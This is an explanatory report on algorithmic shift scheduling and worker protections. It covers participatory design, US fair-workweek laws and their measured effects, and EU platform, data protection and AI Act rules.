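*WeBuildAI* describes an algorithm for distributing donated food. If a school gets four points, a pantry three and a shelter two, the bread goes to the school. The paper reports that letting people take part in designing the algorithm made the process fairer and improved how it distributed donations. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the organization's own decisions.

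A store could borrow this method's most practical feature, a model that each person builds once and that votes for them on every later decision. Voting works less well for schedules, because workers have more to gain from the result. A driver gains little from sending bread to the school instead of the pantry, but every worker who votes on a free Saturday may want it for herself. If Denise and her colleagues all rank themselves first, the result depends on how they rank each other, so popular workers win and anyone can hurt a rival by ranking her last.

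Voting on anonymous claims would reduce this problem. Workers could decide whether a medical appointment should take priority over having worked three Saturdays in a row before anybody knew who would benefit. The models that Lee, Nigam and colleagues built for shift workers also predicted choices between imaginary colleagues far better than choices between schedules, so the technology is better suited to this kind of vote.

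Shifts also depend on each other more than donations do. Giving Denise Saturday off may leave nobody to open on Sunday, and a week has far too many possible schedules for anyone's model to rank. The vote could instead set the weights in the objective function, while the program makes sure enough people are present.

### Who has the time and the confidence?

Sharing control of the schedule takes workers' time. If twenty workers each spend half an hour a week arranging shifts, at $18 an hour they do $180 of work, about 3% of a $6,000 weekly wage bill. If the employer doesn't pay for that time, the manager saves time by using workers' free time. Entering a few preferences takes each worker perhaps five minutes a month, or $30 of work a month for the whole store. The German trial kept its app on a tablet at work so that workers didn't plan shifts at home, but this protects their free time only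 if they have a spare moment during the shift to use it.

Workers who share control of the schedule may not be equally confident in using it. O'Connell and colleagues found self-scheduling less equitable than fixed schedules, and Tucker and colleagues warn that teams may overlook the wishes of less assertive members. The 26 wishes from one German worker fit this concern, although a count of wishes doesn't show who benefited most, since workers with no plans lose nothing by entering no wishes.

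Leaving the schedule to managers doesn't remove favouritism either. In an Australian study, *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, managers overwhelmingly said they tried to handle requests fairly, while many nurses and midwives saw the same colleagues' requests granted each time. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a study from Taiwan, notes that schedules made by hand tend to disadvantage new nurses, who have little leverage.

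Shared scheduling can make it easier for workers to ask for flexible hours. NHS Employers reports that staff without children at a Birmingham hospital trust had hesitated to ask because childcare came first. After a pilot in which nurses planned schedules as a team, staff considered any reason acceptable. The share with a strong sense of collective responsibility rose from 16% to 36%, still a minority.

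### What the employer keeps

Consultation can make a system look legitimate without changing its main decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that participatory projects lack shared principles about what participation means, so one can tell little about a project from the label "participatory". *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people tire of repeated consultation when it changes nothing.

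The German workers changed the app, but they couldn't change when the schedule came out, which many of them cared about most. Planners aimed to release it two weeks ahead, and some workers postponed even doctor's appointments until they saw it. Management didn't want to commit earlier because the home's funding for a resident stopped on the day the person died or left, while it still had to pay the staff it had scheduled. Uhde and colleagues propose a compromise in which each worker knows one or two days of every week well in advance. A useful test of any consultation is whether workers can put issues like the schedule's timing on the agenda.

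Employers can also end the arrangement, as the head nurse did in Bailyn's study, but they have some reasons to keep it. In *I don't think there's necessarily a one size fits all* (Barker, Griffiths and Dall'Ora, 2025), a ward manager in England said that accommodating staff had helped cut sickness absence from more than 10% to 2.3%. Another trust extended team scheduling from two pilot wards to 21, according to NHS Employers' *Implementing team-based rostering across multiple wards* (2026). But one hospital director told Barker and colleagues that "we've gotta go with what individuals want" because nurses were scarce. A store with many applicants has less reason to accommodate its workers.

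### Making the say binding

German law makes it harder for employers to withdraw workers' influence over schedules. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, on when daily work starts and ends and how hours are spread over the week. The council also has a say over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, which covers much scheduling software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. These rights apply only in workplaces that have a council. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces do, though they tend to be the larger ones. A council can also side with the majority, so a worker with unusual needs may still lose out.

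American employers must bargain over hours if their workers have a union, but they can generally impose their final offer after a genuine deadlock. Most gig workers lack even the right to bargain because platforms treat them as contractors. Massachusetts in 2024 and California in 2025 gave ride-hailing drivers a way to unionize and bargain.

In 2021, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with two large unions in Spain that set up a joint committee on its algorithm, in addition to the disclosures that Spanish law requires. Its Italian agreement of the same year introduced employment contracts for 10, 20 or 30 hours a week. Guaranteed hours may do more for couriers than a committee, because a platform that owes couriers hourly pay bears the cost of having more of them than it needs. Records of couriers' hours and earnings before and after such agreements would show whether this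 happens.

### Checking the algorithm together

Workers without a union or a council can still share information. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, rate their clients. A worker can then avoid a client who has refused to pay others, which her own records wouldn't show.

Workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, used pooled data to check a new pay formula in 2020. The old formula paid $5 plus 7.5% of the order, so an $80 order earned $11. The company didn't publish the new one. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker, and the researcher Dana Calacci helped set up a service that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. It compared each payment with what the old formula would have paid. More than 200 people took part, and roughly four in ten were earning less under the new formula.

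A company could dismiss one worker's low payment as a fluke. Hundreds of low payments are harder to dismiss, although people who suspected a pay cut were probably more likely to send screenshots. The 258 British Uber drivers who shared their trip records relied on the same idea. Dispatch is harder to check this way than pay, because a courier's screenshots don't show orders that went to other couriers. Even a complete record wouldn't oblige the company to change anything, but it would give a union or works council something specific to bargain over.

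## Have fair-workweek laws worked?

Nine US cities and the state of Oregon require large employers to publish schedules early and to pay workers for late changes. These fair-workweek laws have given more people two weeks' notice and made it less common to work a closing shift and then open the next morning. They have done much less for workers whose managers cancel their shifts or send them home early, and many employers don't pay what they owe. Critics argue that the laws push people into part-time work, but the main study behind that claim could only roughly identify which workers the laws cover.

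### What the laws require

The table is based on Schneider and Harknett's 2026 review of the ten laws. Where an entry gives a number of hours, the employer owes that many hours' pay on top of wages for time worked.

| Place | Enforced since | Sectors | Notice | Pay if hours move or grow | Pay if hours shrink | Pay for short rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2015 | Retail, food | 14 days | 1–4 hours | 1–4 hours | No rule |
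| New York City (fast food) | 2017 | Fast food | 14 days | $10–15 | $20–75 | $100 if under 11 hours |
| New York City (retail) | 2017 | Retail | 3 days | None | None, but late cuts are illegal | No rule |
| Seattle | 2018 | Retail, food | 14 days | 1 hour | Half of lost pay | 1.5× wage if under 10 hours |
| Emeryville | 2018 | Retail, food | 14 days | 1 hour | 1–4 hours | 1.5× wage if under 11 hours |
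| Oregon | 2019 | Retail, food, hospitality | 14 days | 1 hour | Half of lost pay | 1.5× wage if under 10 hours |
| Philadelphia | 2021 | Retail, food, hospitality | 14 days | 1 hour | Half of lost pay | $40 if under 9 hours |
| Chicago | 2021 | Seven, including retail and health care | 14 days | 1 hour | 1 hour, or half of lost pay within 24 hours | 1.25× wage if under 10 hours |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | Retail | 14 days | 1 hour | Half of lost pay | 1.5× wage if under 10 hours |
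| Evanston | 2024 | Six, including retail and warehouses | 14 days | 1 hour | 1–4 hours | 1.5× wage if under 11 hours |
| Berkeley | 2024 | Seven, including retail and health care | 14 days | 1 hour | 1–4 hours | 1.5× wage if under 11 hours |

Workers can generally refuse hours that an employer adds after publishing the schedule. Most of the laws also let them refuse a clopening (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day) and require employers to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring. Small businesses are mostly exempt. The Los Angeles law covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide, and Seattle's threshold is 500.

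Suppose Denise earns $20 an hour and her store is in Los Angeles. For the Tuesday on-call shift when she wasn't called in, the store would owe her half of four hours' pay, or $40. Her five-hour Friday opening would earn time and a half, which adds $50. Leaving two hours early on Saturday would add another $20. Her pay for the week would rise from $440 to $550. In Philadelphia, the store would owe nothing for the Friday opening, because her nine hours' rest meets the minimum there. In New York City, she would get no extra pay, because the retail rules provide for fines but not for payments to workers.

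### A price on changing the schedule

Most of these laws let employers change the schedule as long as they pay workers for it. Equitable Growth compares this predictability pay to overtime pay, which makes long weeks more expensive but doesn't forbid them.

Without a fair-workweek law, a quiet shop saves $60 by sending home a worker who earns $20 an hour and has three hours left in her shift. If the law requires the shop to pay her half of those lost wages, the shop saves only $30. Her manager should then send her home only if her work in those three hours would be worth less than $30, rather than less than $60 as before.

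The fee for adding hours is usually one hour's pay, however long the extra shift is. At $20 an hour, a two-hour call-in then costs the employer $60 instead of $40, an increase of 50%, while an eight-hour call-in costs $180 instead of $160, an increase of 12.5%. So the fee discourages short shifts that are hardly worth the commute, but does little to discourage employers from asking workers to give up a whole day off. Under most of the laws, the fee is also the same whether the hours are added ten days or two hours before the shift, although the evidence on sleep suggests that the last few days matter most. New York's fast-food payments fit that evidence better, because they rise as the shift gets closer.

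An employer could enter these amounts into its scheduling program. Denise, her colleague and head office would each have chosen a different penalty for a clopening, but the Los Angeles law sets the amount. If the program added $50 to the cost of Denise's Friday opening, it would give the shift to her colleague for an extra $4.

The cost of late schedule changes seems to influence managers rather than the scheduling software. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Caleb Kwon and Ananth Raman, uses records from seven retail chains in Los Angeles that all had the same commercial AI scheduling tool. According to the paper's appendix, none of the chains changed the tool's algorithms or forecasts because of the law. The tool already drafted schedules three to four weeks ahead, so the chains could always have given two weeks' notice by publishing those drafts promptly and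 not changing them.

Some managers do respond to having to pay extra for schedule changes. Equitable Growth's factsheet quotes a clothing-store manager in Seattle who said the store rarely asked people to stay late because "we'd still have to pay the predictive pay if you ask people". Another manager used the money to persuade staff to stay, calling it "an extra perk". Both responses make sense, because the worker is paid for the disruption if the extra hours are worth more to the store than the fee, and otherwise goes home on time.

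Exemptions can let employers change schedules without paying extra. In Seattle, an employer owes nothing extra when a manager messages several employees at once and one volunteers to stay late. This exemption ruled out payment for 38% of the covered Seattle workers whose managers had extended their shifts. Chicago waives payment for added or moved hours if the worker and employer agree in writing beforehand. Los Angeles has six exemptions, including one for workers who volunteer to cover an absent colleague. Workers who freely volunteer probably mind the change less, but some may volunteer because they want good shifts next month.

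### More notice and fewer clopenings

In the broadest evaluation, Schneider and colleagues analysed Shift Project surveys from 2017 to 2023, covering 87,123 workers at 217 large retail and food companies. They used difference-in-differences, as Turunen and colleagues did for Finnish hospitals.

The study separately compared workers in Seattle, Oregon, New York City's fast-food sector, Philadelphia and Chicago with workers in places that never passed such a law, then averaged the five results. Simpler methods that pool the data from all places can compare places with a new law to places that already have one, which distorts the estimate. The table adds the usual margins of error, calculated from the study's published figures.

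| Outcome | Covered workers before the law | Change due to the law, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 | +7 to +19 |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Shift time changed in the past month | 65% | −7 | −12 to −1 |
| Shift cancelled in the past month | 15% | −3 | −7 to +2 |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | −1 | −5 to +2 |

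The first two results held under every method the researchers tried for weighting and matching the data, but the effect on shift times was smaller and less certain under some of them. The laws had no clear effect on cancellations, though the margin of error includes a fall of nearly half. A law could also halve the number of cancellations without changing this figure much, because the survey doesn't record how many each worker had.

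Results varied widely between places. The gain in notice ranged from about 5 percentage points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, and the drop in clopenings ranged from 2 points in Chicago to 15 in New York. Chicago also saw a slight rise in cancellations and changed shift times. Its law began in July 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting restaurant schedules, and the city delayed some enforcement.

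A 2021 study of Seattle alone, by Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, found similar benefits. As Schneider and Harknett summarize it, the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points, while clopenings fell by 6 points, cancellations by 7 and changed shift times by 9. Almost half of the covered workers still got less than two weeks' notice. The researchers had only about a year of data from before the law, so it is hard to check whether schedules in Seattle were already changing differently from those in the comparison cities.

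For *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitzhenley studied Emeryville, a small city beside Oakland. They recruited about one in six of the city's retail and food workers with young children. At the start, 58% of the recruits worked for businesses large enough for the law to cover. The rest worked for smaller firms in the same industries and served as the comparison group. In three rounds, both groups reported every day on their schedules and families.

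The law lowered the chance of a schedule change on any given day by 4 percentage points, about one fewer changed day a month. A drop of this size would remove nearly a third of the changes recorded in Ananat and Gassman-Pines's earlier diaries. Parents also worked fewer but longer days, with no clear change in total hours. This probably saved them some travel and childcare. Only 78 parents took part long enough to be included in the before-and-after comparison, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

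### Did workers sleep better?

Only the Seattle and Emeryville studies measured well-being, and both found better sleep. In Seattle, the share of workers who rated their sleep good or very good rose by 11 percentage points because of the law, and the share who were very or pretty happy rose by 7. The share who had experienced at least one of six kinds of material hardship fell by 10 points. Psychological distress did not clearly change. Parents in Emeryville had less difficulty sleeping, but their mood did not clearly improve.

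The estimated improvement in sleep in Seattle looks too large. In the Shift Project's earlier survey, workers who had lost a shift were 10 percentage points more likely to sleep badly than workers who hadn't. If getting two weeks' notice, or avoiding a cancellation, a clopening or a changed shift, each improved a worker's chance of sleeping well by 10 points, the scheduling improvements in Seattle would together raise the share of good sleepers by only about 3 points. The law may also have reduced repeated disruptions, which the survey doesn't count, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The evidence that sleep improved is stronger than the evidence for how much, because workers in Gap's randomized experiment also slept better on steadier schedules.

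### Two pictures of Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. law aims to make retail workers' schedules more predictable* (2024) describes Angelica Belmont, who worked at a CVS in the city. Before the law took effect in April 2023, the store often called her in for afternoon shifts with a few hours' notice, and she frequently closed at 10 p.m. and opened at 6 a.m. the next day. Her family had more stability afterward.

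A Shift Project study of 1,478 Californian retail workers suggests that her experience was common. Schneider and Harknett estimate that the law raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 18 percentage points. It cut the share with a recent cancellation by 17 points, an on-call shift by 22 and a clopening by 32. Changes to shift times were the only practice that did not clearly become less common. All of these estimates are imprecise because the sample included few workers covered by the law.

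Employers' records show a smaller improvement. Kwon and Raman compared 175 Los Angeles stores with thousands of other stores in the same seven chains. They measured notice from a manager's last edit to a shift, so a shift published three weeks ahead and altered one week ahead counts as one week's notice. Average notice rose by 1.31 days. The share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%.

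The remaining 34.8% includes changes that workers requested and may include others for which the employer paid the fee, so it doesn't measure how often employers broke the law. The records don't show who asked for a change or whether the employer paid the fee. They also omit informal arrangements, such as a manager telling a worker about a shift before entering it.

The two studies disagree most about clopenings. One found a 32-point fall in the share of workers with at least one clopening a month, which means at least 0.32 fewer clopenings per worker each month, or at least 2% of shifts for somebody who works 16 a month. Kwon and Raman estimate that the share of shifts that are clopenings fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and their margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.8 points. The chains in their study may have had few clopenings to begin with, since they are large firms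 with legal departments. For chains of that kind, Kwon and Raman's records are probably more reliable because they don't depend on who answers an advertisement.

Kwon and Raman also checked whether schedules became steadier. They measured how much workers' weekly hours and shift lengths varied, and how often a shift started more than an hour earlier or later than on the same weekday the week before. None of these measures clearly improved.

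This makes sense, because employers owe predictability pay only when they change a published schedule. A store can give Denise Monday mornings one week and Thursday nights the next without paying anything extra, provided it tells her two weeks ahead. If Farkas is right that this week-to-week variation harms workers more than last-minute changes do, the laws penalize employers for the less harmful of the two. Only New York's fast-food rules address week-to-week variation directly. Since 2021, employers there have had to give workers regular schedules, and they can't cut anyone's hours by more than 15% without consent or a genuine economic reason. No study has yet tested whether that rule makes hours steadier.

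The timing of the extra notice fits the law well. It began to grow in the second month and levelled off around the fifteenth. For the first 180 days, the city issued only warnings. Los Angeles also raised its minimum wage in July 2023, but a similar increase a year earlier had no effect on notice. Kwon has received consulting fees from suppliers to some of these retailers, but not from the retailers.

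### Who gets the money

*How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,781 retail and food workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York about what happened the last time their schedule changed. About two thirds had jobs covered by a fair-workweek law, and the rest had similar jobs just outside the city limits.

| What happened | Jobs the law covers | Similar jobs nearby |
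|---|---|---|
| Got the notice that the local law requires | 54% | 42% |
| Got extra pay for a clopening | 63% | 50% |
| Got extra pay for staying late | 59% | 41% |
| Got extra pay for added or moved hours | 60% | 38% |
| Got some pay for a cancelled shift | 72% | 70% |
| Got some pay after being sent home early | 32% | 31% |

The laws appear to make employers pay more often when they add or move hours, but not when they cut them. About two thirds of covered workers sent home early got nothing for the lost time, so sending home the worker with three hours left saves about $50 on average, not the $30 intended under the law.

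Part of the problem is a misunderstanding that saves employers money. Seattle managers told the researchers that on slow days they ask whether anyone would like to leave instead of sending people home, and they believed this made the departure voluntary. Under the city laws that require this pay, the employer still owes it unless the worker suggested leaving first.

The percentages are less reliable than the gaps between the two columns. Half of the workers outside the city limits said they got extra pay for a clopening, which no local law required. Some employers may pay it anyway, and some respondents may have been thinking of overtime. Asked separately, 85% of these workers believed the law gave them at least one of the rights in the survey. The gaps are uncertain too, because Lambert and colleagues have no data from before the laws. After they adjusted for workers' characteristics, the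 differences in notice and clopening pay were no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, but the differences in pay for staying late and for added hours still were.

The study's results also conflict with those of Schneider and colleagues, who found the largest gain in notice, 25 points, in New York and suggested that strong enforcement might explain it. In Lambert's survey, only 31% of the city's covered fast-food workers had two weeks' notice, about the same as in Chicago and far below Seattle's 57%. New York workers had no clear advantage over workers just outside the city. Chains may have changed their practices on both sides of the boundary, which would hide the law's effect in Lambert's comparison, but that wouldn't explain why so few New York workers had two weeks' notice. The two surveys also recruited people differently, and neither used a random sample, so New York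 is weak evidence that enforcement produces compliance.

### Why workers don't complain

City agencies mostly investigate after a worker complains, so enforcement usually depends on workers knowing the rules and being willing to challenge the person who assigns their shifts. In Lambert's survey, about half of the covered workers knew that the law entitled them to some pay for a cancelled or shortened shift. Only 44% had seen a poster about the law at work, and those who had seen one knew more about their rights.

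Refusing a change can also have bad consequences for workers. Among covered workers whose managers had asked them to work extra or different hours, 51% had refused at least once in the past three months, compared with 44% of workers nearby. That suggests the laws make people a little more confident about saying no. But 85% of the covered workers who refused reported at least one bad consequence. Among all who refused, over a third said they got fewer or worse hours in later weeks. The laws forbid retaliation, but a worker would struggle to prove that a bad schedule was a punishment when schedules change every week.

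Los Angeles tries to make this easier by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her using a right under the law. But before she can file a complaint, she must notify the employer in writing and give it 15 days to fix the violation. She can receive up to $500 per violation. A chain that waits for written notice before paying may still save money, because most workers won't send one.

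Investigations that cover a whole chain avoid this problem. CEPR's *Expose the Heist* reports that New York City has won about $80 million under its law for more than 35,000 workers, or about $2,300 each. Such cases take years, partly because investigators have to compare time-clock records with every version of the schedule. Scheduling software already stores those versions with the time of each edit. A city could require employers to use these records to calculate predictability pay automatically and show it on each payslip, so workers wouldn't have to ask for it.

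Petrucci and colleagues, cited by Schneider and colleagues, concluded from interviews with 98 Oregon workers that the state's law was broadly ineffective because employers exploited its ambiguities. The law probably achieved something, since Schneider's analysis of five places found that notice improved in Oregon too. But the notice rule is the easiest to follow and to check, because everybody can see when the schedule goes up.

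### Do the laws cost workers hours?

Predictability pay could make employers more cautious about scheduling people in advance. Suppose a shop might need an extra worker for four hours on Saturday, at $20 an hour, and *p* is the chance that the day is busy. The shop owes half of lost pay if it cancels and one hour's pay if it calls somebody in late. Its expected costs are:

- Schedule her now and cancel if the day is slow: 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*)
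- Wait and call her in if the day is busy: 100*p*

Scheduling her now is cheaper only if *p* is above two thirds. Without the law, the two plans would cost the same. The threshold for a shift of *h* hours is *h*/(*h* + 2), so it rises from 50% for a two-hour shift to 80% for an eight-hour one. The law therefore gives the shop a reason to leave long, uncertain shifts off the schedule. She then works the same hours with less notice if the shop calls her in on busy days, or loses hours if it manages without her.

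The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets* argues that the two penalties offset each other, because paying for cuts encourages employers to schedule fewer people and paying for additions encourages them to schedule more. In this example, the two effects balance only for two-hour shifts. Determining which is larger in practice requires data.

The evidence that workers lose hours comes mainly from *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work* (Yelowitz, 2022). Yelowitz compared retail, hotel and restaurant workers in San Francisco, Seattle, New York City and Oregon with those elsewhere in California, Washington and New York State, using a government survey of 6,912 such workers between 2014 and 2020. Part-time work rose by 9.2 percentage points more where the laws applied. About two thirds of the increase came from people who wanted full-time work, and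 very little from people taking classes or looking after children. Part-time work did not clearly change in other industries, which suggests that a general slump in these places wasn't the cause.

The main weakness is how Yelowitz decided which workers the laws covered. The survey records where people live, but not where they work or who employs them. Yelowitz therefore treated retail, hotel and restaurant workers across whole metropolitan areas as covered. A waiter at a family restaurant in New Jersey counted as covered by New York City's law, which applies to neither New Jersey nor full-service restaurants.

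Misclassifying people in this way normally makes an effect look smaller. If the law covered only a third of the treated group and affected nobody else, a 9-point rise across the group would require a 28-point rise among covered workers. An effect that large seems implausible and would probably have shown up in other studies. Restricting the analysis to large firms, where the laws mostly apply, should also have strengthened the result. Instead, the rise in part-time work fell to 7.6 points, although the involuntary portion of the rise grew from 6.3 to 7.3 points. Excluding people who lived outside the central cities did strengthen the result slightly, to 10.3 points.

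Yelowitz suggests that small firms may have copied large ones because they compete for the same workers, but something else that affected shops and restaurants in these areas could also explain the pattern. The study adjusts for local minimum wages, though it may not account for everything that happened as they rose. Its margins of error are also based on a handful of states, too few for the usual calculation to be reliable. The Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against minimum-wage increases, supported the research.

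Not all the studies that found no effect contradict Yelowitz. Schneider and colleagues asked workers for their store's number or address, so they could identify the covered jobs much better. They found no clear change in weekly hours, wages or benefits. But their margin of error for average weekly hours runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 1, so they could have missed 9% of workers dropping from 40 hours to 25, which would lower the average by only 1.4.

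Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, found no effect on the number of fast-food jobs in New York City. They compared the city with a weighted mix of other places and industries, chosen to match the trend in the city's fast-food employment before the law. However, their data count jobs, so a restaurant that splits one full-time job into two part-time ones appears to add a job. The law may also have had no effect on employment because many employers ignored it.

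Kwon and Raman's records provide the strongest evidence against a large loss of hours. They follow the same employees before and after the Los Angeles law, and the margin of error excludes a drop of more than about 2% in average scheduled hours. Moving 9% of workers from 40 hours to 25 would have reduced average hours by roughly 4%. Part-timers' share of all shifts didn't clearly change either, and the data exclude a rise of more than about 3 percentage points. These results cover seven large chains in one city, so restaurants could have responded differently.

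An earlier version of the same study also covered Philadelphia and Chicago, and found 12% less hiring in Philadelphia. Kwon and Raman dropped both cities because reviewers pointed out that the cities' laws had begun during the pandemic. The Philadelphia result therefore deserves little weight. Hiring in Los Angeles did not clearly fall.

An average effect of zero can also hide gains for some workers and losses for others. In an Oregon study that Schneider and Harknett review, Gruber (2026) found no overall effect on employment or hours in the industries the law covers. But in some of the analyses, men's employment, hours and earnings rose slightly while women's fell, particularly among new hires. Managers may have assumed that men were less likely to need schedule changes, or men may have been more willing to accept changes that broke the law. If so, a law meant to help parents plan could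 have made it harder for some mothers to get hired. However, Schneider and colleagues found a modest rise in the share of covered workers with children, which is evidence against this. Gruber's data also include salaried staff and others the law doesn't cover, so the finding needs to be tested with records from individual employers.

The laws also try to increase workers' hours, but with little visible effect. Employers in Los Angeles have to advertise spare work to current staff for 72 hours before hiring, but they can do this by posting a notice on a board. In Lambert's survey, 56% of covered workers at places that had recently hired said current staff got the first offer, compared with 52% of workers nearby.

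### The newest laws

New York State is extending the idea to building sites. Its Construction Reporting Pay Act takes effect on 8 December 2026 and covers public and private employers, according to Littler's *New York Enacts Construction Reporting Pay Act*. Employers will generally owe pay if they cancel a shift without enough notice, or if workers turn up and get fewer hours than expected. The older laws have had the least visible effect in these situations. Congress has not passed any of the national scheduling bills before it, so most American workers still have no such protection.

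Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 tackles variable hours more directly. It will require employers to offer workers on zero-hours and low-hours contracts guaranteed hours that reflect what they regularly worked over a reference period, which the government expects to be 12 weeks. Employers will also have to give reasonable notice of shifts and pay workers whose shifts they cancel, move or shorten at short notice. The government plans for these rights to start in 2027. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, including how much notice is reasonable and how large the payments will be.

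Under the British rules, someone who averaged 22 hours a week over the reference period would get an offer of about 22 guaranteed hours, and could turn it down to stay flexible. An employer could reduce the guarantee by keeping people's hours low until the period ends. Payroll records would show this as a dip in hours during the reference period and a recovery soon afterwards.

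## What rights do workers have over the algorithm itself?

The Los Angeles scheduling law would make Denise's store pay for her short rest whether a program or a manager assigned her the Friday opening shift. Other laws regulate what data the program may use, what the company must disclose about it, and when a person must check its decisions. The European Union has gone furthest, although its most detailed rules cover only platforms like the one Tomasz works for. The American state laws of 2026 mostly concern hiring, discipline and dismissal, and barely cover weekly schedules.

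### The EU's rules for platforms

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organize work through an app or website. Its rules on automated decisions apply to any system these companies use to make or support decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions about pay, working time and access to jobs. The rules clearly cover dispatch and would have covered Deliveroo's old booking system, but they don't cover the software in an ordinary shop.

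| Right | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers which decisions its systems make or support, the main parameters and their relative importance, by the first working day and before relevant changes |
| Limits on data | Not process data on emotional state or private conversations, not collect data while people aren't working or offering to work, and not predict union activity |
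| Human oversight | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and have a person make any decision to suspend or close an account |
| Explanation | Explain any decision that such a system made or supported, with written reasons for serious ones such as a suspension or refused payment |
| Human review | Answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or pay compensation |
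| Consultation | Consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system, and usually pay for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country |

If Tomasz worked in Milan, the most useful part for him would be the "relative importance" of the parameters. The platform would have to tell him whether refusing jobs affects the offers he gets and roughly how much refusals count compared with his distance from the restaurant. He could then judge whether his refusals might explain his empty half hour.

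The limits on data instead keep some information out of the system. For example, a platform couldn't try to reduce strikes by searching couriers' messages for likely strikers and giving those couriers less work.

Two provisions could change the system more directly. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that violated workers' rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in the future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on employees or endanger their health. This could rule out a bonus that pushes tired couriers to keep riding, but courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

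The health and consultation rules protect only employees, while self-employed couriers get most of the other rights. Which rights couriers have therefore depends on their employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the directive presumes people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption might change dispatch more than any disclosure rule if it means platforms have to pay couriers for waiting.

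### Most countries missed the deadline

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), who cites the news site EUobserver. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed the same countries except Lithuania.

About ten other countries have finished public consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive. France is still drafting its law. Germany and Denmark are among eight countries that had not published a draft. In Greece, where the government is preparing a law, fourteen delivery workers' unions asked for stronger protections in October, Simits (2026) reports in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*. Some workers could lose rights. Stawiska (2026) writes in *Only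 four EU countries met the deadline* that unions warn other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

The European Commission can sue countries that miss the deadline, and the court may fine them. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She has to rely on older laws, most importantly the EU's data protection law.

### What workers won under data protection law

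The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to shops as well as platforms since 2018. It lets people obtain the data a company holds about them. If a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, they can usually also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it and for a person to intervene.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, in three cases brought by drivers. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found no proof that this review was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the closures.

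The other two cases concerned everyday dispatch and pay. The court held that automatically assigning rides and setting fares could also significantly affect drivers, so Uber had to disclose the factors it used and how it weighed them. Ola had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work. The court didn't accept trade secrecy as a general reason to withhold this information.

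None of the rulings required either company to change how it assigned rides, and they didn't stop Uber from extending dynamic pricing across the UK that summer. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber still hadn't properly explained its decisions to two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

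Italy's data protection authority first ordered changes to a scheduling system in 2021. The case concerned Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, which had about 19,000 couriers. Foodinho gave couriers an "excellence" score that determined who could book time slots first, much as Deliveroo's ranking did. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check the accuracy of its data, prevent customer ratings from causing discrimination, and let couriers contest decisions before a human reviewer.

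The second decision, in November 2024, followed an investigation prompted by the death of a courier in Florence. He died in a road accident while working, and Foodinho then sent an automated message closing his account. The authority fined the company €5 million over its handling of the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It also told the company to rewrite its account-closure messages, have trained staff review automated decisions, stop using facial recognition and switch off location tracking when the app runs in the background.

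The authority also had to repeat its demand for safeguards against discriminatory ratings, so its first decision evidently hadn't fixed the problem. The fines were about €140 per courier in both cases. Paying such a fine might be cheaper for a company than rebuilding its dispatch system, unless it expects the next fine to be much larger.

### When the AI Act covers task allocation

The EU's AI Act, which applies beyond platforms, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A dispatch system that uses couriers' acceptance rates fits this description, though one that sends every order to the nearest courier probably doesn't.

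Denise's program is harder to classify. It assigns shifts by availability and wage, which may not count as personal characteristics, but the Act also lists systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship. An integer program may not even be AI in the Act's sense, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some traditional optimization methods. Oddly, a simple program that only minimizes wages might be exempt from rules that would apply to one that learns what each worker wants.

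EU law requires companies that develop high-risk systems to manage the risks, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must put a competent person in charge of this oversight and inform workers before using the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They would make a bad objective function easier to find, but they don't require an employer to give workers' sleep or free time any particular weight.

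### What California and Colorado passed

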